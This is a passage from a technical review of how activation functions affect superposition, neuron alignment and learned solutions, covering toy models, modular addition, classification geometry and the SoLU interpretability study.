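which changes the length of the vector but keeps it on the same line. Bird calls such functions *isotropic*. In a network that uses them, one can rotate a layer's neurons at will, and Bird exploits this to rewrite a dense layer as one-to-one connections without changing the network's output. It would make little sense to ask what a particular neuron in such a network means.

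The symmetry argument is weaker than it may look, because the neuron axes can be special without forcing features to line up with them. The rotated ReLU network above works if we add 1 to both pre-activations and subtract it again after the ReLU. Neither pre-activation is then negative on these inputs, so ReLU has no effect and the mixed neurons work perfectly.

Whether the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes also depends on how the network uses the activations. Suppose the activation function squares each entry and the layer adds up the results. The hidden vector $(1, -1)$ gives $1 + 1 = 2$, and the rotated vector $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ also gives 2. The sum is the vector's squared length, which no rotation changes, so this function singles out no axes even though it is elementwise. In a transformer, each neuron has its own write direction, which removes most of this freedom to rotate, although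 different sets of neurons can still give the same bilinear function (discussed later).

ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU all act on each neuron separately, so the argument predicts a privileged basis for all three. It doesn't predict which of them will align features with neurons the most.

### Does the function cause the alignment?

If the activation function causes alignment, moving its axes should move the activations too. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this with a version of tanh whose axes can point anywhere. For perpendicular unit vectors $b_i$ it amounts to

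$$f(h) = \sum_i \tanh(h \cdot b_i)\, b_i$$

Ordinary tanh is the case where the $b_i$ are the neuron axes. Bird trained small autoencoders on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). These fully connected networks compress an image and then rebuild it, and Bird examined the compressed layer. In the smaller networks the activation function came only after this layer, so any effect on the layer's activations had to come through training.

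To measure alignment, Bird took two of the function's axes, rotated a cone through the plane containing them, and recorded the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone at each angle. If the activations align with the axes, this fraction peaks when the cone points along one. In the main MNIST network, which had 24 neurons in the compressed layer and was tested with a cone reaching 26 degrees from its centre, the peaks appeared only after training. They reached about 90% of the test images in some planes but were close to zero in many others. In a ten-neuron network, the activations followed the function's axes, and Bird found almost no signal when repeating the sweep with the ordinary neuron axes or with random ones.

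In one exception, Bird used a function with one more axis than the layer had neurons, and the activations in the small networks gathered between the axes. In another, some networks with the usual number of axes showed a signal only with a much wider cone. Alignment also didn't guarantee that a neuron responded to anything understandable. Bird hand-picked a few CIFAR neurons that seemed to respond to understandable properties, such as woodland as opposed to sky and water, but other neurons responded much the same to every category.

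In a second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version, $\tanh(\|h\|)\,h/\|h\|$, which has no special axes. The two functions agree only on the neuron axes. For example, ordinary tanh turns $(1, -1)$ into $(0.76, -0.76)$, while the isotropic version gives $(0.63, -0.63)$. Bird trained five CIFAR autoencoders with each function, all with 18 neurons in the compressed layer, and projected the activations onto planes through pairs of neuron axes.

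With ordinary tanh, the activations gradually formed narrow beams, mostly along the axes or the diagonals between them, while with isotropic tanh they stayed in roughly round clouds. The isotropic networks had about 2,000 points close enough to the planes to count. The ordinary networks had about the same number early in training, but about 200,000 by the end. Bird saw a similar contrast with Leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative input through, so the effect doesn't depend on tanh levelling off at large inputs.

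The jump from 2,000 to 200,000 exaggerates how many images are involved. A vector that lies along one neuron axis falls in 17 of the 153 planes and is counted in each, so about 12,000 images could account for all 200,000 points. Bird also judged the shapes by eye, and the method produces faint clusters on the axes even from random data, because the planes cross there. I wouldn't expect either problem to cause a hundredfold increase in only one set of networks.

 

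A more serious problem is that isotropic tanh can only rescale the whole vector, so it can't switch one feature off and leave another alone. The two kinds of network therefore differ in what they can compute as well as in their symmetry.

Bird's results are reasonable evidence that elementwise functions encourage alignment, at least in small image autoencoders. They may not apply to language models. Bird used plain gradient descent with momentum and no normalisation, because other components can also single out axes. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, so it could favour the neuron axes too. Both studies also used functions that no major language model uses, so they can't show whether SwiGLU aligns features more or less than ReLU.

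### Why features share

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the opposing pressure in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each of which is a feature by definition. A feature is 0 with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild it:

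$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the loss weights errors on more important features more heavily. Without the ReLU, the optimal network keeps the $m$ most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when all five were always on. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

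Opposite pairs work because the ReLU removes negative interference, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. When both features of a pair are on at equal strength, they cancel and the network loses both. But if each is independently on 10% of the time, exactly one is on in 18% of cases and both are on in 1%. Replacing the ReLU with a square would break this arrangement, because interference of −1 would become 1.

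This network can't show whether features line up with neurons, because its hidden layer has no activation function. Replacing $W$ by $OW$, for any rotation $O$, rotates $h$ but leaves $W^\top W$, and therefore the output, unchanged. Elhage and colleagues next added a ReLU to the hidden layer, with ten features and five neurons. When features were on at least half the time, each neuron in the best network represented a single feature. When they were on 8% of the time or less, every neuron represented several. But the hidden ReLU did nothing useful in this task, and when the network had hidden biases, training made them positive, which bypassed the ReLU, much like the repair described earlier.

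Their last version made the network's neurons useful by having it compute the absolute value of 100 features with 40 neurons. Since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, an exact answer takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. Every neuron served one feature when features were common, and every neuron was highly polysemantic when features were on 0.1% of the time. At frequencies in between, the neurons for the most important features tended to serve only one feature, while others served several. Many neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several more, so they would have looked monosemantic to someone who checked only their strongest activations.

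All of these hidden neurons used ReLU. It made alignment possible, but how often the features occurred determined how much of it there was.

### Capacity in a layer of squares

In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that he had replicated several of the experiments and that the *phase diagrams* looked quite different depending on the activation function. These diagrams show whether the network drops a feature, makes it share a dimension with others or gives it its own dimension, for each combination of sparsity and importance.

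Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, then derived such a map exactly for neurons that square their input. They define the *capacity* of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has capacity 1. Each member of an opposite pair has ½, and three equally long features at 120 degrees in a plane have ⅔ each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

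The network has to compute $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, by adding up its squared neurons and a constant. Its output is therefore $\|Wx\|^2 + b$. Expanding this gives $x_i^2$ the coefficient $\|w_i\|^2$, which should equal $v_i$. It also gives every pair of features an unwanted term $2(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_i x_j$. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best constant leaves an expected squared error of

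$$(k-1)\sum_i \left(\|w_i\|^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

Here $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, called the kurtosis. It is 3 for a normal distribution and grows as inputs become sparser. The first term is the loss from representing features badly, and the second is the loss from interference. Sparsity raises the first term relative to the second, which favors sharing.

Scherlis and colleagues then rewrote the interference in terms of capacity and solved for the best vector lengths. The benefit of giving feature $i$ slightly more capacity comes to

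$$2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{(k-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2$$

If $k$ is above 3, this benefit shrinks as $C_i$ grows, so it is better to spread capacity over several features. If $k$ is below 3, the benefit grows with $C_i$, and the best solution gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. At exactly 3, sharing brings no advantage. For inputs that are nonzero with probability $p$ and uniform around zero when they are nonzero, $k = 1.8/p$, so sharing helps when features are on less than 60% of the time.

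For example, suppose a model has three neurons and six features, each active 10% of the time, and five of the features have importance 1. By their formulas, the sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above about 2.1, gets none if it is below about 0.18, and shares dimensions with other features in between. A polynomial activation function therefore doesn't prevent superposition, even though squaring can't remove interference the way ReLU does.

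When Scherlis and colleagues replaced the square with ReLU or GELU, in both the network and its target, the map kept the same general shape. Changing the task made a clearer difference. In the compression task of Elhage and colleagues, features that shared dimensions often did so in separate pairs, pointing in opposite directions, while in the squared network all the features that shared dimensions overlapped in one large group. Such a group would make neurons harder to interpret, since each would mix many features instead of two.

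A feature can have a capacity of 1 here without having its own neuron. The squared network adds up its neurons with equal weight, so, as in the earlier example, rotating them changes neither the error nor the capacities. The result therefore describes how many features share the space but doesn't settle whether they line up with neurons.

### Swapping functions in the toy model

Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, tested six activation functions in the compression network of Elhage and colleagues. With ReLU, features shared dimensions under almost all conditions once sparsity passed 90%. GELU and Swish look very similar to ReLU, but with them many features still had their own dimension at high sparsity, and usually at most two features shared one. With sigmoid, features began to share dimensions at any sparsity above zero. With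 SoLU, a function designed to make neurons easier to interpret (discussed later), all the features were mixed at every sparsity.

Tanh produced almost no superposition because it turns negative inputs into negative outputs, while the targets lie between 0 and 1. It therefore can't set negative interference to zero as ReLU does. The comparison might have come out differently with targets between −1 and 1, since the ranking of functions depends partly on how well their outputs match the data.

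An informal survey later tried 26 more functions in the same network, and a follow-up repeated this with different code. Similar-looking functions sometimes gave very different amounts of superposition with almost the same loss. For some functions, the results differed between the two rounds. Sigmoid produced a lot of superposition in the first round but rather little in the second, and squared ReLU behaved like ReLU in the first but produced little superposition in the second. The work was exploratory, with no predictions made in advance, so it is best treated as a source of hypotheses. Both the survey and Lad and Kostolansky's work applied the function to the output and left the hidden layer linear, so neither provides evidence about whether features align with hidden neurons.

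### Toy features and real neurons

The toy models also have features that are fixed in advance. Each input coordinate is one feature, independent of the others in the basic versions, and the loss specifies how much it matters. Researchers can therefore see exactly how the network represents each feature, but the network never has to discover a feature or build one out of others. An activation function that makes features share neurons less in a toy model might lead a language model to learn different features, or fewer of them.

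The evidence that features align with neurons in trained networks is mixed. According to the forum post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or 1.7%. The same post cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which neurons in vision models were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. GPT-2's GELU gives every feedforward layer a privileged basis, so a privileged basis is not enough to make most neurons easy to explain. Superposition is not necessarily the cause, because features could be spread across neurons without outnumbering them, or a neuron could represent one feature that is too complicated for a short explanation.

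## Do different nonlinearities learn different solutions to the same task?

A network trained on a small arithmetic or classification task has to find its own features, unlike the toy models of superposition. Researchers can still work out by hand what a good solution looks like, then train networks with different activation functions and check whether they all reach it.

### Addition on a clock

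The most studied of these tasks is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers $x$ and $y$ between 0 and $p-1$ and must output the remainder of $x+y$ after division by $p$. A clock does this with $p=12$, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, so it has to learn that the numbers form a circle. It outputs a score for each of the $p$ possible answers.

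Trained networks usually turn the numbers into angles. Let $\omega = 2\pi k/p$ for some whole number $k$, the frequency. Then $\cos(\omega x)$ repeats every $p$ steps, which takes care of the remainder. The network still has to get from the cosines of $x$ and $y$ to the cosine of their sum, and for that it needs a nonlinearity. Suppose a neuron's input weights follow a cosine, so that its pre-activation is $\cos A + \cos B$, with $A = \omega x + \theta$ and $B = \omega y + \theta$. The shift $\theta$ is the neuron's phase. Squaring gives

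$$(\cos A + \cos B)^2 = \cos^2 A + \cos^2 B + 2\cos A\cos B$$

and the product-to-sum identity turns the last term into

$$2\cos A\cos B = \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

Since $A + B = \omega(x+y) + 2\theta$, the neuron's output contains the cosine of the sum, along with some unwanted terms.

The neuron's output weight for each candidate answer $j$ is $\cos(\omega j + 2\theta)$. By the same identity,

$$\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\theta)\cos(\omega j+2\theta) = \tfrac12\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + \tfrac12\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\theta)$$

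The term with $x+y-j$ is largest when $j$ is the right answer, whatever the neuron's phase $\theta$. The other term depends on $\theta$ and averages out over neurons with different phases. This works only if the output phase is twice the input phase, because otherwise $\theta$ would not cancel in the first term.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds up all the terms for a squaring network with evenly spread phases and equally many neurons at every frequency. When $p = 23$ and the inputs $x$ and $y$ differ, the right answer scores 10.5, up to a common scale. The unwanted terms produce false peaks of 4.75 at the answers to $x+x$ and $y+y$, and every other answer scores −1, so the right answer always scores highest.

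### Swapping the function after training

He and colleagues trained their main network with ReLU rather than a squaring nonlinearity. It had 512 neurons and no biases, and it learned from all 529 pairs of whole numbers below 23. Its weights still followed the squaring solution closely. Each neuron had nearly a single frequency, its output phase was twice its input phase, and the phases were spread evenly around the circle. They then replaced ReLU in the trained network without changing any weights.

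| Function at test time | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% | 0.000 |
| Absolute value | 100% | 0.000 |
| $z^2$ | 100% | 0.000 |
| $z^4$ | 100% | 0.000 |
| $z^8$ | 100% | 0.051 |
| $e^z$ | 100% | 0.001 |
| $z$ (identity) | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| $z^3$ | 3.6% | 3.891 |

Random guessing would get 4.3%. The functions that fail are *odd*, meaning that $\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$. An *even* function has $\phi(-z) = \phi(z)$, and any function is the sum of an even part and an odd part. For ReLU these are

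$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12|z| + \tfrac12 z$$

The odd part of the nonlinearity cancels because the phases are evenly spread. For almost every neuron with phase $\theta$, there is another at the same frequency with a phase close to $\theta + \pi$. The second neuron's input weights have the opposite signs, so if the first neuron's pre-activation is $z$, the second's is $-z$. But the second neuron's output phase is $2\theta + 2\pi$, which is the same angle as $2\theta$, so both neurons have the same output weights. Together they contribute $\phi(z) + \phi(-z)$, which is $|z|$ for ReLU, $2z^2$ for the square, and zero for the identity and the cube.

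So the same weights, with the same features in the same directions, solve the task with either a threshold or a multiplication. This is more direct evidence of shared features than equal losses in two separately trained networks would be. However, the result depends on having enough neurons for the phases to pair up, and it doesn't show that a network trained with squares from the start would learn these weights.

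### Training with each function from the start

There are theoretical reasons to expect similar weights. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem by Morwani and colleagues about squaring networks with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. If such a network makes the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one as large as possible for its weight size, every neuron must be a single-frequency cosine whose two input phases add up to its output phase. (The theorem allows $x$ and $y$ different phases. When they are equal, this is the doubling rule.)

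That theorem describes the best network, which training might not find. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies the start of training, when all weights are small and only the activation function's behaviour near zero matters. On balanced data, the linear part drops out and the coefficient of $z^2$ determines how fast the cosines grow. Near zero, GELU is about $0.5z + 0.4z^2$ and Swish is about $0.5z + 0.25z^2$, so both partly square their input. Tanh and sine have no $z^2$ term. The theory doesn't cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

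*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) provides the most direct test. Swaroop trained networks of 256 neurons on 30% of the pairs for $p = 97$, using three random seeds for each of five activation functions. The table shows how closely output phases matched the sum of the input phases among neurons with one clear frequency. For the square activation, it leaves out neurons whose weights had shrunk to zero.

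| Activation | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Phase correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 100.0% | 1.00 |
| GELU | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Swish | 99.4% | 1.00 |
| Square | 99.6% | 1.00 |
| Tanh | 99.6% | 0.05 |

ReLU, GELU, Swish and the squaring function all led to the same phase rule, but not to identical weights. Swaroop found that the ReLU network's input weights were closer to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value, than to cosines. To see why, he hand-built networks with each waveform. With 128 neurons and ReLU, square waves gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines 74.8%. With the squaring function, cosines gave 99.97% and square waves 98.6%. ReLU and squaring therefore seem to favour slightly different waveforms for the same solution.

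The ReLU weights were not perfect square waves either. In a true square wave, the component at three times the main frequency is a third as strong as the main one, but in Swaroop's widest networks this ratio was about 0.22. He et al. also saw small components at three and five times the main frequency, but their weights looked much more like plain cosines. They used a different modulus and trained on every pair, which may explain the difference.

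Tanh is the real exception. Its output phases either matched the sum of the input phases or differed from it by exactly half a turn. Swaroop doesn't explain this, but a likely reason is that tanh is odd, so a neuron can only produce the useful even part if a bias or an offset in its weights shifts it away from zero. Tanh curves downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones, so neurons shifted in opposite directions would need output weights with opposite signs, which is equivalent to a phase difference of half a turn. Swaroop's idealised copies of the tanh networks had no biases or offsets and scored below 1%, which fits this explanation.

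Squaring also made training harder. About 47% of the neurons in Swaroop's squaring networks ended up with practically zero weights. He et al. found training with squares unstable because the neurons with the best starting phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output. Normalising the updates reduced the problem. So even when a network with a polynomial activation can represent the same good solution as a ReLU network, it may be less likely to learn it.

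### A shorter route with sine

Sine is odd, so putting it into the trained ReLU network of He and colleagues should fail for the same reason as the cube. But a network designed around sine has a much simpler solution. Give each number $x$ the input weight $2\pi x/p$, which is a straight ramp instead of a wave. If the inputs add up to $s$, the pre-activation is $2\pi s/p$, and the sine function ignores any full turns. A second neuron with a bias of $\pi/2$ computes the cosine of the same angle. With output weights $\sin(2\pi j/p)$ and $\cos(2\pi j/p)$, the score for answer $j$ is

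$$\sin\tfrac{2\pi s}{p}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{p} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi s}{p}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{p} = \cos\tfrac{2\pi(s-j)}{p}$$

which is highest at the right answer. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, use this idea to prove that two sine neurons are enough to add any number of inputs. Without biases, two neurons are still enough for any fixed number of inputs.

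A ReLU network without biases provably needs at least $(m-p)/(p+2)$ neurons to add $m$ numbers modulo $p$. This minimum grows slowly with $m$, reaching only eight neurons for 811 numbers and $p=97$. When $m$ is no larger than $p$, as in ordinary two-number addition, the bound is zero or negative and so sets no minimum.

A more restrictive theorem in the same paper shows that a ReLU network without biases can't be exactly right for two input lengths unless they differ by a multiple of $p$. Suppose $p=97$ and the inputs are three 1s or five 1s. The network receives only the count of each number, so the second input is 5/3 times the first. Without biases, this multiplies every score by 5/3 too, so the same answer scores highest for both inputs. But the right answers are 3 and 5. The same argument rules out a squaring network without biases. With biases and enough neurons, a ReLU network could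 fit any finite set of lengths, so the limitation comes from the missing biases as much as from ReLU.

Huang and Li also prove that for ReLU, sine, sigmoid and Swish, the number of training examples that guarantees good accuracy grows roughly as $p$ times the number of neurons. Sine has the advantage because two neurons are enough, so about $p$ examples will do (ignoring logarithmic factors), provided training finds weights that fit them all. For very wide networks, they prove bounds that don't depend on width, but the ReLU bound gets exponentially worse as $m$ grows. They attribute this to their method of proof, and their trained ReLU networks separated right answers from wrong ones by much more than the proof assumes.

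In their experiments, sine networks needed fewer neurons and fewer examples than ReLU networks to reach the same accuracy. The difference was largest when the networks were trained on sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested on sums of up to 811. Given enough data, sine networks without biases stayed almost perfect, while ReLU networks did poorly even on the training lengths and fell to chance on long sums. The ReLU networks had no biases either, so the theorem already ruled out a perfect fit. Huang and Li ran a fairer test by training a one-layer transformer to add three numbers, with the length fixed and sine, ReLU or GELU in the feedforward layer. Sine again needed substantially fewer examples.

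The ReLU and sine solutions both produce the cosine of the sum, but they compute it differently. The ReLU network's input weights put each number on a circle, and the nonlinearity combines the circles. The sine construction's input weights add the numbers on a straight line, and the nonlinearity wraps the total around the circle. Huang and Li compared accuracy and margins, which doesn't establish that their trained sine networks use this construction, although near-perfect accuracy on sums of 811 numbers would be hard to explain without something like it.

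### Labels or inputs

Many classification tasks give a network much more freedom in how to solve them than modular addition, where an exact answer requires a particular kind of structure. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compares tanh with ReLU on one such classification task.

The simplest version of the task has four clusters of random points, two labeled 0 and two labeled 1. Suppose the clusters are French numbers, French words, English numbers and English words, and the network, which has one hidden layer, has to tell French from English. It can do this without representing which tokens are numbers, so it can either keep that information or discard it.

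Alleman and colleagues measured the result in four ways. They tested whether a linear classifier could read the trained grouping (French or English) and the untrained ones (such as number or word) from the hidden layer. They also made a table $K$ of the similarity between every pair of inputs, as measured in the hidden layer, in the raw inputs and in the labels, and compared the tables with

$$C(K_1,K_2) = \frac{\text{Tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\text{Tr}(K_1K_1)\,\text{Tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

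which is 1 when two tables are proportional. The *parallelism score* is the cosine similarity between the English-to-French direction among numbers and the same direction among words. The last measure is whether a classifier that learned French from numbers alone also works on words.

Tanh and ReLU networks both learned the labels well. In tanh networks the hidden layer came to resemble the labels, with high parallelism and good transfer from one condition to the other, while in ReLU networks it stayed closer to the inputs. Groupings the networks weren't trained on remained fairly easy to decode in both, but training made them easier to decode in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks. This suggests that the nonlinearity affects which features a network keeps, as well as how it arranges them.

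The explanation lies in how each neuron learns. With fixed output weights, a neuron's input weights change by

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\,\phi'(w \cdot x_i)\,x_i$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is the error on input $i$ times the neuron's output weight, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the activation function. Suppose two clusters share a label and give a neuron pre-activations of 2 and −0.5. The ReLU slopes are 1 and 0, so the neuron learns only from the cluster that already activates it and becomes more specialised. The tanh slopes are 0.07 and 0.79, so the neuron learns mostly from the other cluster until it responds to both. A squaring neuron would have slopes of 4 and −1. It would amplify its strongest response even faster than ReLU does, much like the runaway growth that He and colleagues saw in their squaring networks.

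Unlike ReLU, tanh levels off at both ends and is symmetric around zero, and either property could matter here. To separate the two, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, which makes it level off at both ends but not symmetric. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, while shifting ReLU to be linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off is therefore the main cause of the difference between tanh and ReLU networks. GELU and SwiGLU keep growing for large inputs, so they would probably behave more like ReLU, but these experiments didn't include them.

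The difference also depended on the task. When no straight boundary could separate the clusters by label, neither tanh nor ReLU produced the label geometry in a single layer. As the labels became easier to separate, tanh networks switched to this geometry abruptly, while ReLU networks moved towards it gradually. Heavy noise during training made tanh networks more like ReLU networks. Alleman and colleagues found the same contrast, with varying strength, in networks with five and ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, including ResNet-18.

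Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, later derived much of this mathematically for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Instead of tanh they used erf, a similar S-shaped function. Let $\nu$ be the strength of the interaction between two properties divided by the strength of the property of interest, with one value for the inputs and one for the targets. In a linear network, which the erf network closely follows under weak regularisation, the parallelism at the end of training is

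$$\alpha = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}$$

If the targets have no interaction, $\nu_y = 0$ and parallelism is perfect whatever the inputs look like. For ReLU, even such clean targets give perfect parallelism only when $\nu_x$ is at most 1. At $\nu_x = 2.7$, their ReLU formula gives a parallelism of only 0.2. (These values are for pre-activations, and the ReLU result assumes that the two properties are equally strong.)

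### How far the results agree

ReLU and tanh lead to different solutions in both modular addition and the cluster tasks, but for different reasons. Tanh differs in modular addition because it has no even part, and in the cluster tasks because it levels off at both ends. A ReLU capped at 1 has an even part and levels off at both ends, so it might well behave like ReLU in modular addition even though it behaves like tanh on clusters. Ranking activation functions on a single scale from "same features" to "different features" would therefore be a mistake.

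The tasks also differ in how much they constrain the solution. Modular addition requires a phase rule, and networks with four quite different activation functions all learned the same one. The cluster networks could answer correctly with or without the extra information, and their activation function affected how much of it they kept. Predicting text probably involves both situations, but we can't tell from these experiments in what proportion.

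None of these networks is a language model, and Huang and Li's transformer learned only to add numbers. The closest evidence from a language model comes from Yang and colleagues, who replaced GELU with the identity in the feedforward layer just before the final residual stream of Gemma 4 E2B. They compared the directions between translated words, such as "man" and "hombre", for 18 bilingual concepts. The directions became more parallel for all 18, and linear classifiers transferred about one percentage point better on average. If the layer is gated, as in earlier Gemma models, this change makes it bilinear. But they made the change after training, so their test doesn't show which features Gemma would have learned if it had been trained with a bilinear layer.

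## Can an activation function be designed to make neurons understandable?

Developers adopted GELU and SwiGLU because these functions lowered the loss. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic instead designed an activation function to give more neurons a meaning that a person could recognise. They tested it in language models of up to about 50 billion parameters.

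### Making neurons compete

They started from GELU, which is close to $x\,\sigma(1.7x)$. The sigmoid in that formula depends only on the neuron's own pre-activation. They replaced it with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The result is the *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \text{softmax}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

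Here $x$ is the vector of pre-activations. Each neuron's activation depends on every other neuron in its layer, so two vectors and a function of one number no longer fully describe a neuron.

Suppose four neurons have the pre-activations $(4, 1, 4, 1)$. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6 and $e^1$ about 2.7, the shares are 0.476 and 0.024, and

$$\text{SoLU}(4,1,4,1) \approx (1.91,\ 0.02,\ 1.91,\ 0.02)$$

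The strong neurons started out four times as large as the weak ones and end up 80 times as large. When all four neurons are equal, each gets a quarter of the total:

$$\text{SoLU}(1,1,1,1) = (0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$$

SoLU might align features with neurons because it shrinks a feature spread over several neurons much more than a feature with its own neuron. For example, $(4,0,0,0)$ and $(2,2,2,2)$ have the same length, but SoLU turns the first into $(3.79, 0, 0, 0)$, which is almost as long as before, and the second into $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which is only a quarter as long. This works against superposition, which relies on spreading features across neurons.

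### The cost and the repair

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then followed the SoLU with a LayerNorm, a common normalisation step that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation.

This removed the penalty. At every size, from 1 layer to 64, the SoLU model performed like a baseline model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. Neither model did consistently better on question-answering and other tests, and training slowed by less than 1%.

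They had added the LayerNorm to help training, but came to believe that it also let superposition back in. Multiplying a vector by a positive constant doesn't change its LayerNorm. The sum in the softmax is the same for every neuron, so it cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x\,e^{x})$$

On the right, each neuron computes $x\,e^x$ from its own pre-activation, so the later layers receive the same vector with or without the division that makes neurons compete. The division changes only the activations that researchers record before the LayerNorm. SoLU can still affect what the model learns, because $x\,e^x$ rises much more steeply than GELU, but some of the apparent gain could come from where researchers record the activations.

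A feature can be hidden. Suppose one feature is spread over the second and third of four neurons, while the first neuron has a different, strong feature.

| Features active | Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out only | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.37, 0.37, 0) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| Both | (4, 1, 1, 0) | (3.58, 0.04, 0.04, 0) | (1.73, −0.57, −0.57, −0.60) |

When the spread-out feature is active alone, LayerNorm restores it to full size, and its two neurons are 2 higher than the others. When the strong feature is active too, the same two neurons are only 0.03 higher than the inactive fourth neuron. The network can therefore use the spread-out feature whenever no strong neuron is active. But someone looking at the SoLU activations would see values of 0.37 next to values of 3.58 and might well ignore the smaller ones.

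### The blinded study

To test whether SoLU neurons were easier to understand, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the baseline at each of five model sizes. They added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660.

Three of the authors judged the neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single pattern, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

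| Model | Baseline | SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain of 25 percentage points appeared at all four of the smaller sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers the gap was about five neurons out of 60, so there may have been no real improvement. Elhage and colleagues didn't know why the gain shrank. One possibility they raise is that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a judge can't work out in two minutes.

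The model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the baseline and SoLU. This suggests that normalisation accounts for part of the gain, though a sample of 60 is too small to estimate precisely how much.

SoLU also helped the researchers interpret neurons in practice. They had previously made almost no progress with the first feedforward layer of ordinary models, despite considerable effort. In a one-layer SoLU model, they found a neuron for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of the mixed-case strings that occur in such text. In larger SoLU models, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a neuron for numbers that count people.

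### What the strongest examples leave out

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the hidden features directly. They collected passages that activated a neuron at many strengths, both before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described parts of the body. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, passages that didn't fit were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

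That would be expected if LayerNorm restores features that SoLU has shrunk. The evidence is informal, since the author knew which passages were which and counted them for only one neuron, although the team had the same impression of other neurons. The recovery in performance also fits this explanation, but it is weaker evidence because LayerNorm may just have made training easier, as the team originally intended.

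If the account is right, SoLU makes some features easier to find and others harder. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the hidden features were essential to the model's performance and arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model. They still considered SoLU an improvement because they understood many more features than before.

In a note added after publication, the researchers were more pessimistic about the study's measure, which considers only strong activations. They had hoped that neurons with a single meaning when strongly active would usually keep a single meaning when weakly active. Further experiments made this seem less likely, especially when someone deliberately tries to make the strong activations clear. They concluded that the measure was probably a poor guide for designing architectures.

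SoLU is particularly likely to benefit from this flaw because it shrinks weak activations relative to strong ones. A neuron that responds strongly to one feature and weakly to five others can look much cleaner after SoLU, even if it still responds to all six. One judge, who was less willing to ignore small activations, rated about 20% of baseline neurons and about 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable. SoLU may work better than the averages suggest, or it may have made the activations this judge objected to too small to notice.

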